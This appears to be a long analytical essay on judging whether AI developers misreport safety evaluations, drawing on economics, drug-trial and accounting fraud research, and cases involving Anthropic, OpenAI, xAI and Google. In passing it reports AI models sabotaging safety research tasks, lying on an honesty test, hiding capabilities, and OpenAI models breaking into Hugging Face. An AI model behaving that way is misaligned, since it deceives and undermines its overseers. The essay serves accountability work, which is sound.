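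Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. Suppose many developers each know their own score on a safety test, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and nobody can lie. If readers assume that a silent developer scored 50, the average, every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Those still silent then average 25, so every developer above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can assume that a silent developer got the worst result.

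Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the argument fails if readers can't tell whether a result exists. Suppose each developer has run the test with probability p, and one that hasn't run it can't prove that it hasn't. In the same example, developers publish only scores above

100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If 75% of developers have run the test, the cut-off is 33, and those who score lower do better by staying silent. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no result, and their models would average 50 if tested. Another 25 have scores below 33, with an average of 17. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they expect a score of 33 from any developer who is silent. That is better than reporting a score of 10. Even when 99% have run the test, developers who score below 9 still do better by staying silent.

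The empty cell for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's benchmark table is a case of this kind. The argument also weakens when a developer has another reason to withhold a result, such as that it would help attackers or competitors. And it assumes that readers are suspicious when a result is missing. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested that assumption with paid volunteers in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), and found that people who received no information guessed too generously about what the sender was hiding.

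Before drawing conclusions from a result's absence from a disclosure, an analyst should look for evidence that the result exists. A reference to the test in an appendix would be enough, as would a framework that requires the developer to run it.

### What the drug regulator's files revealed

Medicine offers a rare chance to count unpublished results, because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, including unfavorable ones. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in medical journals.

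The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only three appeared as negative. Someone who read the journals would have counted 48 successes in 51 published trials, or 94%, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Selective publication also made the drugs' average effect look 32% larger.

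Turner and colleagues could measure the distortion precisely from the files, but they could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. The files contained no evidence of who intended the distortion.

An AI version of a trial registry would record each important test before it began. The entry would give the model version, the benchmark, the number of questions, the tools and computing time, the planned number of runs and any threshold that mattered. Afterwards the developer would add the result or explain why it abandoned the test. Readers would then know that a result existed, the condition Dye found missing. A developer that tried 27 versions would have 27 entries. For tests of weapons knowledge, a government institute could keep the details confidential and confirm that the entries were complete.

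Developers could fairly object that they test unfinished models constantly, and that registering every run would make the important ones hard to find. The registry could cover only release candidates and tests that the developer may cite in public. A harder problem is that a benchmark can be run in hours, without the hospitals and patients that a drug trial needs, so a developer could secretly run the test first and register it only if the result was good. To prevent this, someone would have to compare the registry with the company's computing logs.

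Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, say, three private versions at a time.

### Checking a disclosure for gaps

Without a registry, the analyst has to compare documents. The table lists four gaps worth checking in any release.

| Gap | Possible innocent reason | What to ask the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark from the last release has disappeared | The test had become too easy, or had faults | The new model's score on it |
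| The card gives results only before safeguards, or only after them | The other tests were unfinished | The missing set of results |
| The card doesn't explain the elicitation | Security or trade secrets | Prompts, tools, attempts and computing time, or an outside expert's confirmation of them |
| The card is late or absent | Too few staff | The dates of the tests, and what managers had seen by the release |

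To find dropped benchmarks, the analyst lists every test in the developer's last few releases and notes when the developer stopped reporting each one. If the tests are public, an outsider can run them on the new model and see whether the missing results are worse than the published ones. Suppose a developer's previous card had 30 benchmarks, and the new model does worse than the old one on nine of them. The new card leaves out six of the 30, including five of those nine. If the omissions were unrelated to the results, an overlap at least that large would happen about one time in 220.

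This calculation treats the benchmarks as unrelated, so the analyst should count similar tests as one if the developer dropped them together. Motivated reasoning could also produce the pattern without any attempt to deceive.

Developers can test a model before adding safeguards, to measure what it is able to do, and again afterwards, to measure what it will do for a user who asks. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a review for the research group FAR.AI, compared which of these results several developers had reported. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported only tests before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only tests after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. For Llama 3.1, Meta offered little more than a statement that it had not detected a meaningful increase in attackers' abilities. Alibaba reported only basic tests after safeguards for Qwen-2.5,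 and the review found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1.

Bowen and colleagues showed why testing only capability or only refusal isn't enough. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on a set of questions about hazardous chemistry, so a capability test alone would have made them look about equally risky. But when the researchers turned the questions into requests that an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, so a refusal test alone would have made it look about as risky as o1, even though it scored only 45% on the questions.

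These models are old, and findings about omissions go out of date quickly. The review is dated July 2025 but still describes OpenAI's o3 card as forthcoming, although OpenAI had published it in April. An analyst who reports that something is missing should give the date of the search.

Missing elicitation details are harder to spot, because a score looks complete without them. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025, and let each company's safety team comment on the grades.

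The best-reported test in o3's report met or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. For Opus 4 the best was 11 of 23, and for Gemini it was 5 of 19. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. They all lacked full details of elicitation, a sample question, and a clear statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. An omission shared by every developer is poor evidence that any one of them meant to deceive.

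Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made its scores look like modest progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of one test. But the experts' scores were available from outside sources, and a reader trying to judge the danger would have wanted them.

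In the other example, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to choose one answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later had the models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after o3's report came out, so OpenAI's choice of format looks honest, even though it happened to make the company look better.

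When a developer publishes a model card late, readers lack its evidence during the weeks when most of them are deciding whether to use the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental, which explains part of the delay, but the public was already using the model. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new model, so a similar delay may break the law.

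A late card alone is weak evidence of concealment, because overworked teams also miss deadlines. The dates inside the card can help to distinguish the two. If the developer finished its tests only after the launch, it released the model without knowing the results, which suggests carelessness or recklessness. If it had an unfavourable result before the launch and published it weeks afterwards, a lack of time for testing can't explain the delay.

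## Reading the documents for warning signs

A developer can mislead readers with its wording even when every published number is right and no result is missing. It might weaken a promise shortly before it becomes hard to keep, or announce a reassuring conclusion that its own tests don't support. An outsider can look for both using only the published documents.

### Comparing versions

To compare versions of a system card or safety framework, the analyst should:

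1. Save a dated copy of each version, along with any change log or version history. Critics' articles are worth saving too, because they also change.
2. Run a program that compares the texts line by line, and discard changes to spacing, page numbers and links.
3. Split each remaining change into its parts, and record whether each part became stricter or looser.
4. Date the change, and compare that date with the release of the first model it affects.
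5. Record whether the developer announced the change in a summary, showed it only in a marked-up copy, or didn't mention it.

Splitting a change into parts is useful because one rewrite can make a threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. In the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic printed the old and new versions of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons side by side and called the change a clarification. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the new wording is harder to meet, so a model that falls short of it might still have met the old one. In the table, "stricter" means that more models would meet the threshold under the new wording.

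| Part of the threshold | Old wording | New wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps attackers | Can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Looser |
| Attackers | Moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Stricter |

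The essay is right that the new wording requires more help from a model, which is probably the most important part. But the new wording also covers less destructive weapons, so the threshold isn't simply higher. The choice of wording may have decided the result by August, when Anthropic judged that its models might significantly help attackers but still fell below the new threshold. Anthropic had announced the change, though, so this isn't a case of concealment.

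Developers also announce changes that make them look worse. In the summary of its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It said that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

The comparison should include scores for older models, because developers reprint them in new cards. The Opus 4.8 card gives revised scores for Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp and on a test of computer use, and footnotes attribute the changes to new settings and a bug fix. If a developer lowered an old model's score without such a note, the new model would look like a bigger advance.

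The analyst also needs to know which document the law covers. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect, while the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. The article presents the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies and has accused several developers of breaking them.

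### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4.

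Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, which turned the levels into sets of safeguards that the company didn't have to define in advance. The main version history did not highlight that the promise was gone, but a marked-up comparison linked from the same page discussed it. Lovely updated the article to mention this.

After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the 2023 commitment had also required "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was nearing a threshold, and that these were missing.

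Lovely was right that Anthropic had dropped part of its promise. But Anthropic says it did so about seven months before the release, so the policy in force in May 2025 no longer required the missing tests. The word "quietly" is partly fair. Anthropic didn't hide the change, since anyone could open the comparison, but few readers would, and Anthropic could easily have added a line to the main history.

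One reader of the article suggested that Anthropic might not have broken even the original promise. The company had applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without determining that Opus 4 definitely needed them, so it could argue that it hadn't yet "reached" ASL-3. This defence is rather technical, because Anthropic made the promise so that the next set of rules would be ready in time, and a model that might already need ASL-3 is a good reason to have them ready.

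A changed promise isn't a misstatement in itself. It would support a charge of misreporting if Anthropic had claimed in 2025 that it had kept every commitment since 2023, but Lovely doesn't quote any such claim.

The timing of a different change is more suspicious. Another reader noted that Anthropic weakened its security requirements about a week before the release, and Lovely agreed that this was the more significant retreat. A company that loosens a rule days before it first applies may have found that it couldn't comply. It may also have found the rule badly drafted, since a company tends to examine a rule closely for the first time when it is about to apply.

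### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the release of any model with a "high" risk rating until safeguards are in place, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was its first to be rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution in its introduction and states that the company is "activating the associated safeguards".

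*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released such a model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

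OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the system card had clarified it. OpenAI had written in the card that a model needed the extra protections only if it had both high hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

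The documents support the Midas Project's reading of what the framework required. As Nolan describes it, the rule depends on the cybersecurity rating, and the condition about autonomy appears only in the later card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI could have amended it before releasing the model.

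OpenAI has a better case for its claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model, found that it completed none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. It lost track of its reasoning between stages and failed to adapt when its assumptions proved wrong. But the Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI itself credited GPT-5.3-Codex with "proficiency in autonomous operations" and with sustained progress "across long horizons". Those phrases describe its performance in hacking exercises, so they don't directly contradict the company's claim, but they are in tension with it.

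OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy. OpenAI could defend the difference, since the model had passed all three of its hacking thresholds but had not shown autonomy in the indirect tests. An analyst should ask what those tests were and what score would have changed the decision.

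OpenAI published its narrower reading in the same document that announced the first model to which the rule applied. This timing is suspicious but not very informative, because a company that discovered late that it had missed a requirement might do the same as an honest company that first noticed the rule was unclear when it had to apply it. A draft of the framework that mentioned autonomy and was dated before OpenAI tested the model would strongly support OpenAI's account.

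According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Somebody at OpenAI had therefore seen the problem before the release, so an oversight is very unlikely. The acknowledgment is also evidence against an attempt to hide the issue. A sincere reading of a badly written rule, motivated reasoning and recklessness all remain possible. The weakest part of the disclosure is the introduction, where OpenAI said it had activated the associated safeguards but didn't mention that it had left out some that critics considered mandatory.

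No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the dispute. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same protections, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The break-in made the protections look more important, but doesn't show what the framework required in February.

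Gallagher reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. An analyst should check whether the August text contained that exception. If it didn't, xAI broke its own rule, whether or not it meant to.

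Google promised to run new safety tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said its existing tests still applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. That didn't show it had kept its promise, which depended on performance, not the underlying model. Google then said it had run additional tests. If it had, it may have kept its promise to test, and the remaining complaint would be that it hadn't published the results.

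### Following a conclusion back to its evidence

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher notes that Karnofsky didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But under such pressure a company may state its conclusion more firmly than its tests allow. To check, the analyst starts with the conclusion and works backwards:

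1. Copy the exact claim, including words such as "low" or "somewhat".
2. List the tests that the developer cites for it, with their scores.
3. Find the score that would have changed the conclusion, and the reason for choosing it.
4. Check how much elicitation went into each test.
5. Look for results elsewhere in the document that point the other way.

Many reports from 2025 fail at the third step. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why it still placed o3 below the danger threshold. Google reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model did not yet consistently help with the hardest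 stages of weapons work, but it didn't say what score would have changed that conclusion.

Anthropic's reports had similar gaps. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 had no dangerous hacking ability, but for one group of tests it reported only that the model generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. Anthropic also wrote in the Sonnet 3.7 report that it no longer considered one of its biology tests valid for ruling out danger, but in the Claude 4 report it again cited scores below the threshold on that test, without the warning. An analyst would notice the missing warning only by comparing the two reports.

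Weak elicitation can also undermine a conclusion. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. When it allowed several attempts, the recalculated score was about 0.72. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests didn't support it. A gap in the reasoning is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, not proof that the conclusion is false.

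OpenAI explained its reasoning better in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. It defined the High threshold, named three skills that serious attacks had required, and chose a test for each. It also warned that success on all three tests would not prove that a model had High ability. Oddly, though, OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wasn't consistent enough for a High rating, even though it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI used for consistency, and the new model scored 90%.

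OpenAI gave each model 102 attempts, three at each of 34 problems. Even if all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.5 points, so the 3-point gap is only 0.7 standard errors. Irregular also found GPT-5.3-Codex broadly similar to its predecessors. OpenAI was either too cautious about the new model or not cautious enough about the old one. It gave the new model the more cautious, less flattering rating, which is weak evidence that it wasn't trying to make GPT-5.3-Codex look safe.

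The summary in the Opus 4.8 card fits the results less well. Anthropic wrote that the model was "somewhat less robust" than Opus 4.7 against some attacks, such as hidden instructions in a web page, but that its safeguards closed the gap in practice. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* compares this claim with the detailed results. In one test, an attacker could try up to 200 times to take over a model operating a computer. With safeguards on, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 14.3% against Opus 4.7. The safeguards may have closed the gap in other settings, but not in this one. Anthropic published these figures, so the problem is an overgenerous summary rather than a missing result.

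The essay also questions Anthropic's decision to skip biological weapons tests with human experts for Opus 4.8. Anthropic skipped them because it judged that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already examined. But on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic replied in the card that its marking program had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. That may well be true, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had re-marked the answers and published the corrected score. Mythos Preview did better on most of the other biology tests, which supports Anthropic's overall judgement.

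Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found the same pattern on a larger scale. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that several of Anthropic's best results depended on private tests, large computing budgets or settings that outsiders couldn't use. It also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

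Simula's most serious complaint was that a reassuring headline had played down worsening safety results. The researchers called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented Mythos 5 as better than the evidence showed. In tests by AISI, the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. That ratio alone doesn't show how serious the change was, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. An analyst should look up the underlying rates before repeating it.

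Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about contamination and about how its models compared with theirs. A practice that developers share is poor evidence of deceit, as with the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in every report they graded, but it can still give readers a false impression.

### Did a chart hide a jump in ability?

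Charts can also mislead through their scales. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic plotted the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, against the average number of tokens it used. The token axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. Such an axis could make a real advance look small. Suppose an old model needs 100,000 tokens to reach a score that a new one reaches with 10,000. The saving takes up 90% of the width of an ordinary axis from 0 to 100,000, but only half the width of a logarithmic axis from 1,000 to 100,000.

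The case for concealment is weak here. The logarithmic scale applies to tokens, not scores, so it doesn't shrink the vertical gap between the two models. Anthropic stated the scale in the caption, where it also reported that Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort matched the best result of Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. The summary table gives both models' scores, 69.2% and 64.3%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8 capabilities and reactions*, read the chart without apparent difficulty and concluded that extra effort could make up for about one generation of models. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to advertise the gain, because this is a coding benchmark.

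This complaint applies better to the card's wording. Anthropic's summary described Opus 4.8 without safeguards as "somewhat more capable" than Opus 4.7 on most hacking tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reports that, on a test of attacks against the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 produced a fully working attack on 8.8% of targets, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. "Somewhat" is a mild word for a sevenfold increase in a dangerous ability, even if the increases on other tests were smaller.

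### Warning scores from accounting

All this reading takes time, and accountants have long tried to automate theirs. Messod Beneish combined eight signs of manipulation into what became known as the M-Score, in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999):

M = −4.84 + 0.920R + 0.528G + 0.404A + 0.892S + 0.115D − 0.172E + 4.679T − 0.327L

Seven of the variables compare one year with the year before, and a value of 1 means no change. R rises when unpaid customer bills grow relative to sales, G when profit margins fall, and A when a larger share of assets is hard to value. S rises when sales grow, D when the company writes off equipment more slowly, E when selling and administrative costs grow relative to sales, and L when debt grows relative to assets. The eighth variable, T, is the part of the year's profit that the company hasn't received in cash, divided by its assets.

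A company with no changes and no such profit scores −2.48. Suppose its sales then rise from $100 million to $120 million, while the amount its customers owe rises from $10 million to $24 million. R becomes 2 and S becomes 1.2. If nothing else changes, the score rises to −1.38, which is above −1.78, a common cut-off for suspicion. The company may have recorded sales that never took place, or it may have given new customers longer to pay.

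Beneish compared 74 manipulators with 2,332 other companies. Among the companies he had set aside to test the model, the score caught about half of the manipulators and wrongly flagged about 7% of the rest. A flag is therefore useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 7. But if 100 of every 10,000 companies manipulate their accounts, the score will flag about 50 of them and about 700 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 15 will be correct.

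Patricia Dechow and colleagues used a much larger sample to build the F-Score in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (2011). At its standard cut-off, their simplest version caught about 69% of misstated annual accounts but also flagged about 36% of the others, a likelihood ratio of just under 2. The score can help a regulator decide which accounts to read first, but it can't support an accusation.

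*Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina, 2012) looked for signs of deceit in the language of almost 30,000 transcripts of calls between company executives and investors. It labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to the accounts discussed in it. On calls labelled deceptive, executives referred more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "you know", and less often to value for shareholders. Chief executives also used more extreme positive words. Models based on word choice did 6% to 16% better than random guessing on calls that weren't used to build them. The labels were imperfect, because an executive may have sincerely believed figures that later proved wrong.

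These methods transfer badly to AI disclosures. Beneish had 74 known manipulators, and Dechow's team had several hundred misstated annual accounts. No comparable collection exists of AI disclosures that a court or regulator has found to be deliberately false. A score trained on disputed cases such as GPT-5.3-Codex would predict whether a company is likely to be accused, rather than whether it is deceiving anyone.

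AI safety disclosures also aren't standardized like company accounts. Every listed US company reports its sales and unpaid bills under the same rules each year, while AI developers choose their own tests and replace them as models improve. More importantly, bookkeeping links a company's figures. A company that invents a sale must also invent a payment or show an unpaid bill, and the M-Score is designed to detect such traces. A developer that adds 5 points to a benchmark score doesn't have to change any other number. At most, the score may look odd beside the model's results on similar tests, but models often improve unevenly without any misreporting.

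Language cues have an even weaker basis here. Larcker and Zakolyukina studied executives whose remarks were partly unscripted, but many people draft a system card, and lawyers may revise it. Language models can also rewrite the text or contribute to it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card, for example, includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. A cheerful phrase may therefore reflect the habits of an editor or a model. A company that learned which words looked suspicious could also have a model remove them in seconds.

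## Judging how a developer responds to a challenge

An honest team and a dishonest one can publish the same sentence in a system card, so in many cases the documents alone can't show whether an error was deliberate. The teams' behavior is more likely to differ once someone challenges the claim, because the developer then has to explain the discrepancy and outsiders can check whether the explanation is true.

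### What an honest explanation predicts

In the invented weapons test, the developer reported 52% and an independent laboratory later got 66%. Suppose the developer replies that its marking program rejected 28 correct answers because of their format. If that is true, the analyst should find four things:

1. The fault exists. The old program still gives 104 out of 200 when someone runs it again on the saved answers.
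2. Mending the fault closes the gap. The repaired program gives about 132, and the extra marks go to answers in the unusual format.
3. The fault left traces elsewhere. Other tests that used the same program also scored too low, including benchmarks on which a low score hurt the company.
4. The developer can show the data, meaning the answers, both versions of the program and the dates of any changes.

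A company that made up the 52% would struggle to produce all this. For illustration, suppose that 10% of such misstatements are deliberate, and that the repair closes the gap in 90% of honest cases but only 15% of deliberate ones. A failed repair is then 8.5 times as likely in a deliberate case as in an honest one (85% versus 10%), so it raises the probability of deceit from 10% to 49%. A successful repair lowers it to about 2%.

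It is easy to overlook how much of a discrepancy a bug fix accounts for. Large programs nearly always contain real bugs, so a company looking for an excuse can usually find one. It is harder to find a bug that changed the score in the right direction and by enough to explain the discrepancy. If fixing the bug recovers only six of the 28 answers, the developer still has to explain the other 22.

A developer that passes this test probably didn't invent its number, but it may still have been negligent, because a real bug can result from carelessness.

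### How Volkswagen's explanations failed

In the best-documented test of an excuse, Volkswagen defended its diesel cars for more than a year before admitting that it had cheated.

1. **The independent measurement.** In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work and published it in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the standard test in a laboratory.
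2. **The explanation.** Volkswagen told the California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that various technical problems and unexpected driving conditions had caused the high readings.
3. **The recall.** In December 2014 the company began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem.
4. **The retest.** In May 2015 the California board began testing updated cars in the laboratory and on the road. Emissions had fallen somewhat but were still far too high. The board's engineers then designed a new laboratory test that repeated one part of the standard one over and over, and emissions rose as it went on.
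5. **The admission.** The regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company could account for the results. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised an official test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only then.

The first measurement didn't prove deceit, because two cars are a small sample and both might have been faulty. But the BMW's result had already ruled out some excuses, since bad equipment or unusually harsh routes should have affected that car too. An analyst who challenges one developer's score should likewise run the same set-up on a competitor's model whose published score is undisputed.

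When Volkswagen recalled its cars and said that new software would fix them, its vague excuse became a prediction that regulators could test by updating a car and measuring it again. The result was strong evidence because they also measured the car under conditions that Volkswagen hadn't prepared for. The updated car would have passed the standard test, as it had before the update. For the same reason, when a developer says it has fixed an AI model, an analyst should test the model on fresh questions and slightly altered settings as well as on the original benchmark.

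Volkswagen's recall could have helped hide its emissions cheating. When the company pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that employees had known the recall's update helped cars switch off their emission controls sooner outside a test. A developer's fix therefore needs its own check, especially if outsiders can't see what else the developer changed at the same time.

One failed explanation is weak evidence of deliberate misreporting, because honest engineers often misdiagnose faults. Suppose an honest team's diagnosis is wrong 40% of the time, and an invented one fails 90% of the time. One failure is then only 2.25 times as likely from a dishonest team as from an honest one, while three in a row are about 11 times as likely, if the failures are independent. The analyst should ask for each explanation in writing before testing it, because otherwise the company can later say it meant something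 else.

The regulators also had leverage, since Volkswagen couldn't sell its new diesels without their approval. Most people who question an AI developer's score can only publish their doubts and wait for a response.

### Reflection 70B

HyperWrite, a small AI company, went through a similar sequence in a few weeks. In September 2024 its head, Matt Shumer, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. He said it was built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and published scores including 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 79.7% on MATH, a harder set. Artificial Analysis tested the downloadable version and found it did worse than the Llama model it supposedly improved on.

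Shumer said that something had gone wrong when his team uploaded the model's files. This explanation was easy to test, because a correct upload should have let outsiders reproduce the reported scores. They still couldn't after new uploads.

Shumer also gave some testers access to a private version over the internet, which did better. This could not support his explanation, because the testers could not tell which model was answering them. Users soon reported that the service sometimes identified itself as Claude and seemed to delete the word "Claude" from its answers. They suspected that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's model. Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself.

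In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a longer account along with the model, the data and the testing code. He denied that the service had relied on another company's model. He also blamed a bug in the testing code for two inflated scores, which he corrected to 95.2% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH. The other scores changed much less.

This second explanation was better than the first because Chaudhary named a specific bug and released the code so that others could look for it. But the bug affected only two of the scores, and it didn't explain the problems with the upload or what users had seen from the private service. Meta's explanation for Llama 4, which blamed hosting software, was incomplete in the same way.

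The Reflection 70B disclosure was at least careless. Shumer advertised record scores before anyone outside the project had reproduced them, and kept defending them after the first attempts to do so failed. Reports that the private service was running Claude suggest deliberate misreporting, but Chaudhary disputed them, and the failed excuse about an upload doesn't establish who knew what the service was running.

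### Asking for the data

Medicine has some evidence on how much a request for data can uncover. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of the trials he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, while for the other 373 he had only the manuscript, with its averages and summary tables. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought it had too much false data to be trusted.

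| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-level spreadsheet | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Manuscript only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle could find problems in the spreadsheets because people who invent data often copy it. For example, some columns contained blocks of values that were repeated further down, which no summary table would show.

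The two groups aren't directly comparable. The journal at first requested spreadsheets mainly for trials that had aroused suspicion, and later required them for trials from certain countries, so the first group probably contained more bad trials. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If false data had been only a tenth as common in the second group as in the first, the second group would still have contained about 16 such trials, but Carlisle found six. His categories also describe the data, not the researchers' motives, and some researchers may have made honest mistakes with a spreadsheet.

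The AI equivalent of a patient's row is the result for a single question, with the model's full answer, the mark, the settings and the time. Analysts can use these records to confirm the total and to investigate how it was produced. Transcripts, which record every step the model took, would show whether a tool crashed or whether the model refused to try or found the solution online. Timestamps could expose motivated reasoning. If a team struck out 28 "lucky guesses" the day after it first saw a score of 66%, the timestamps would show that sequence, while the final table would show only the revised score of 52%.

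Developers have good reasons not to publish full transcripts, which would spoil a private benchmark and, on a weapons test, might contain dangerous instructions. A body such as AISI could inspect them in confidence. Declining to publish is therefore very weak evidence of deliberate misreporting, but a developer that also refuses a confidential inspection is harder to excuse.

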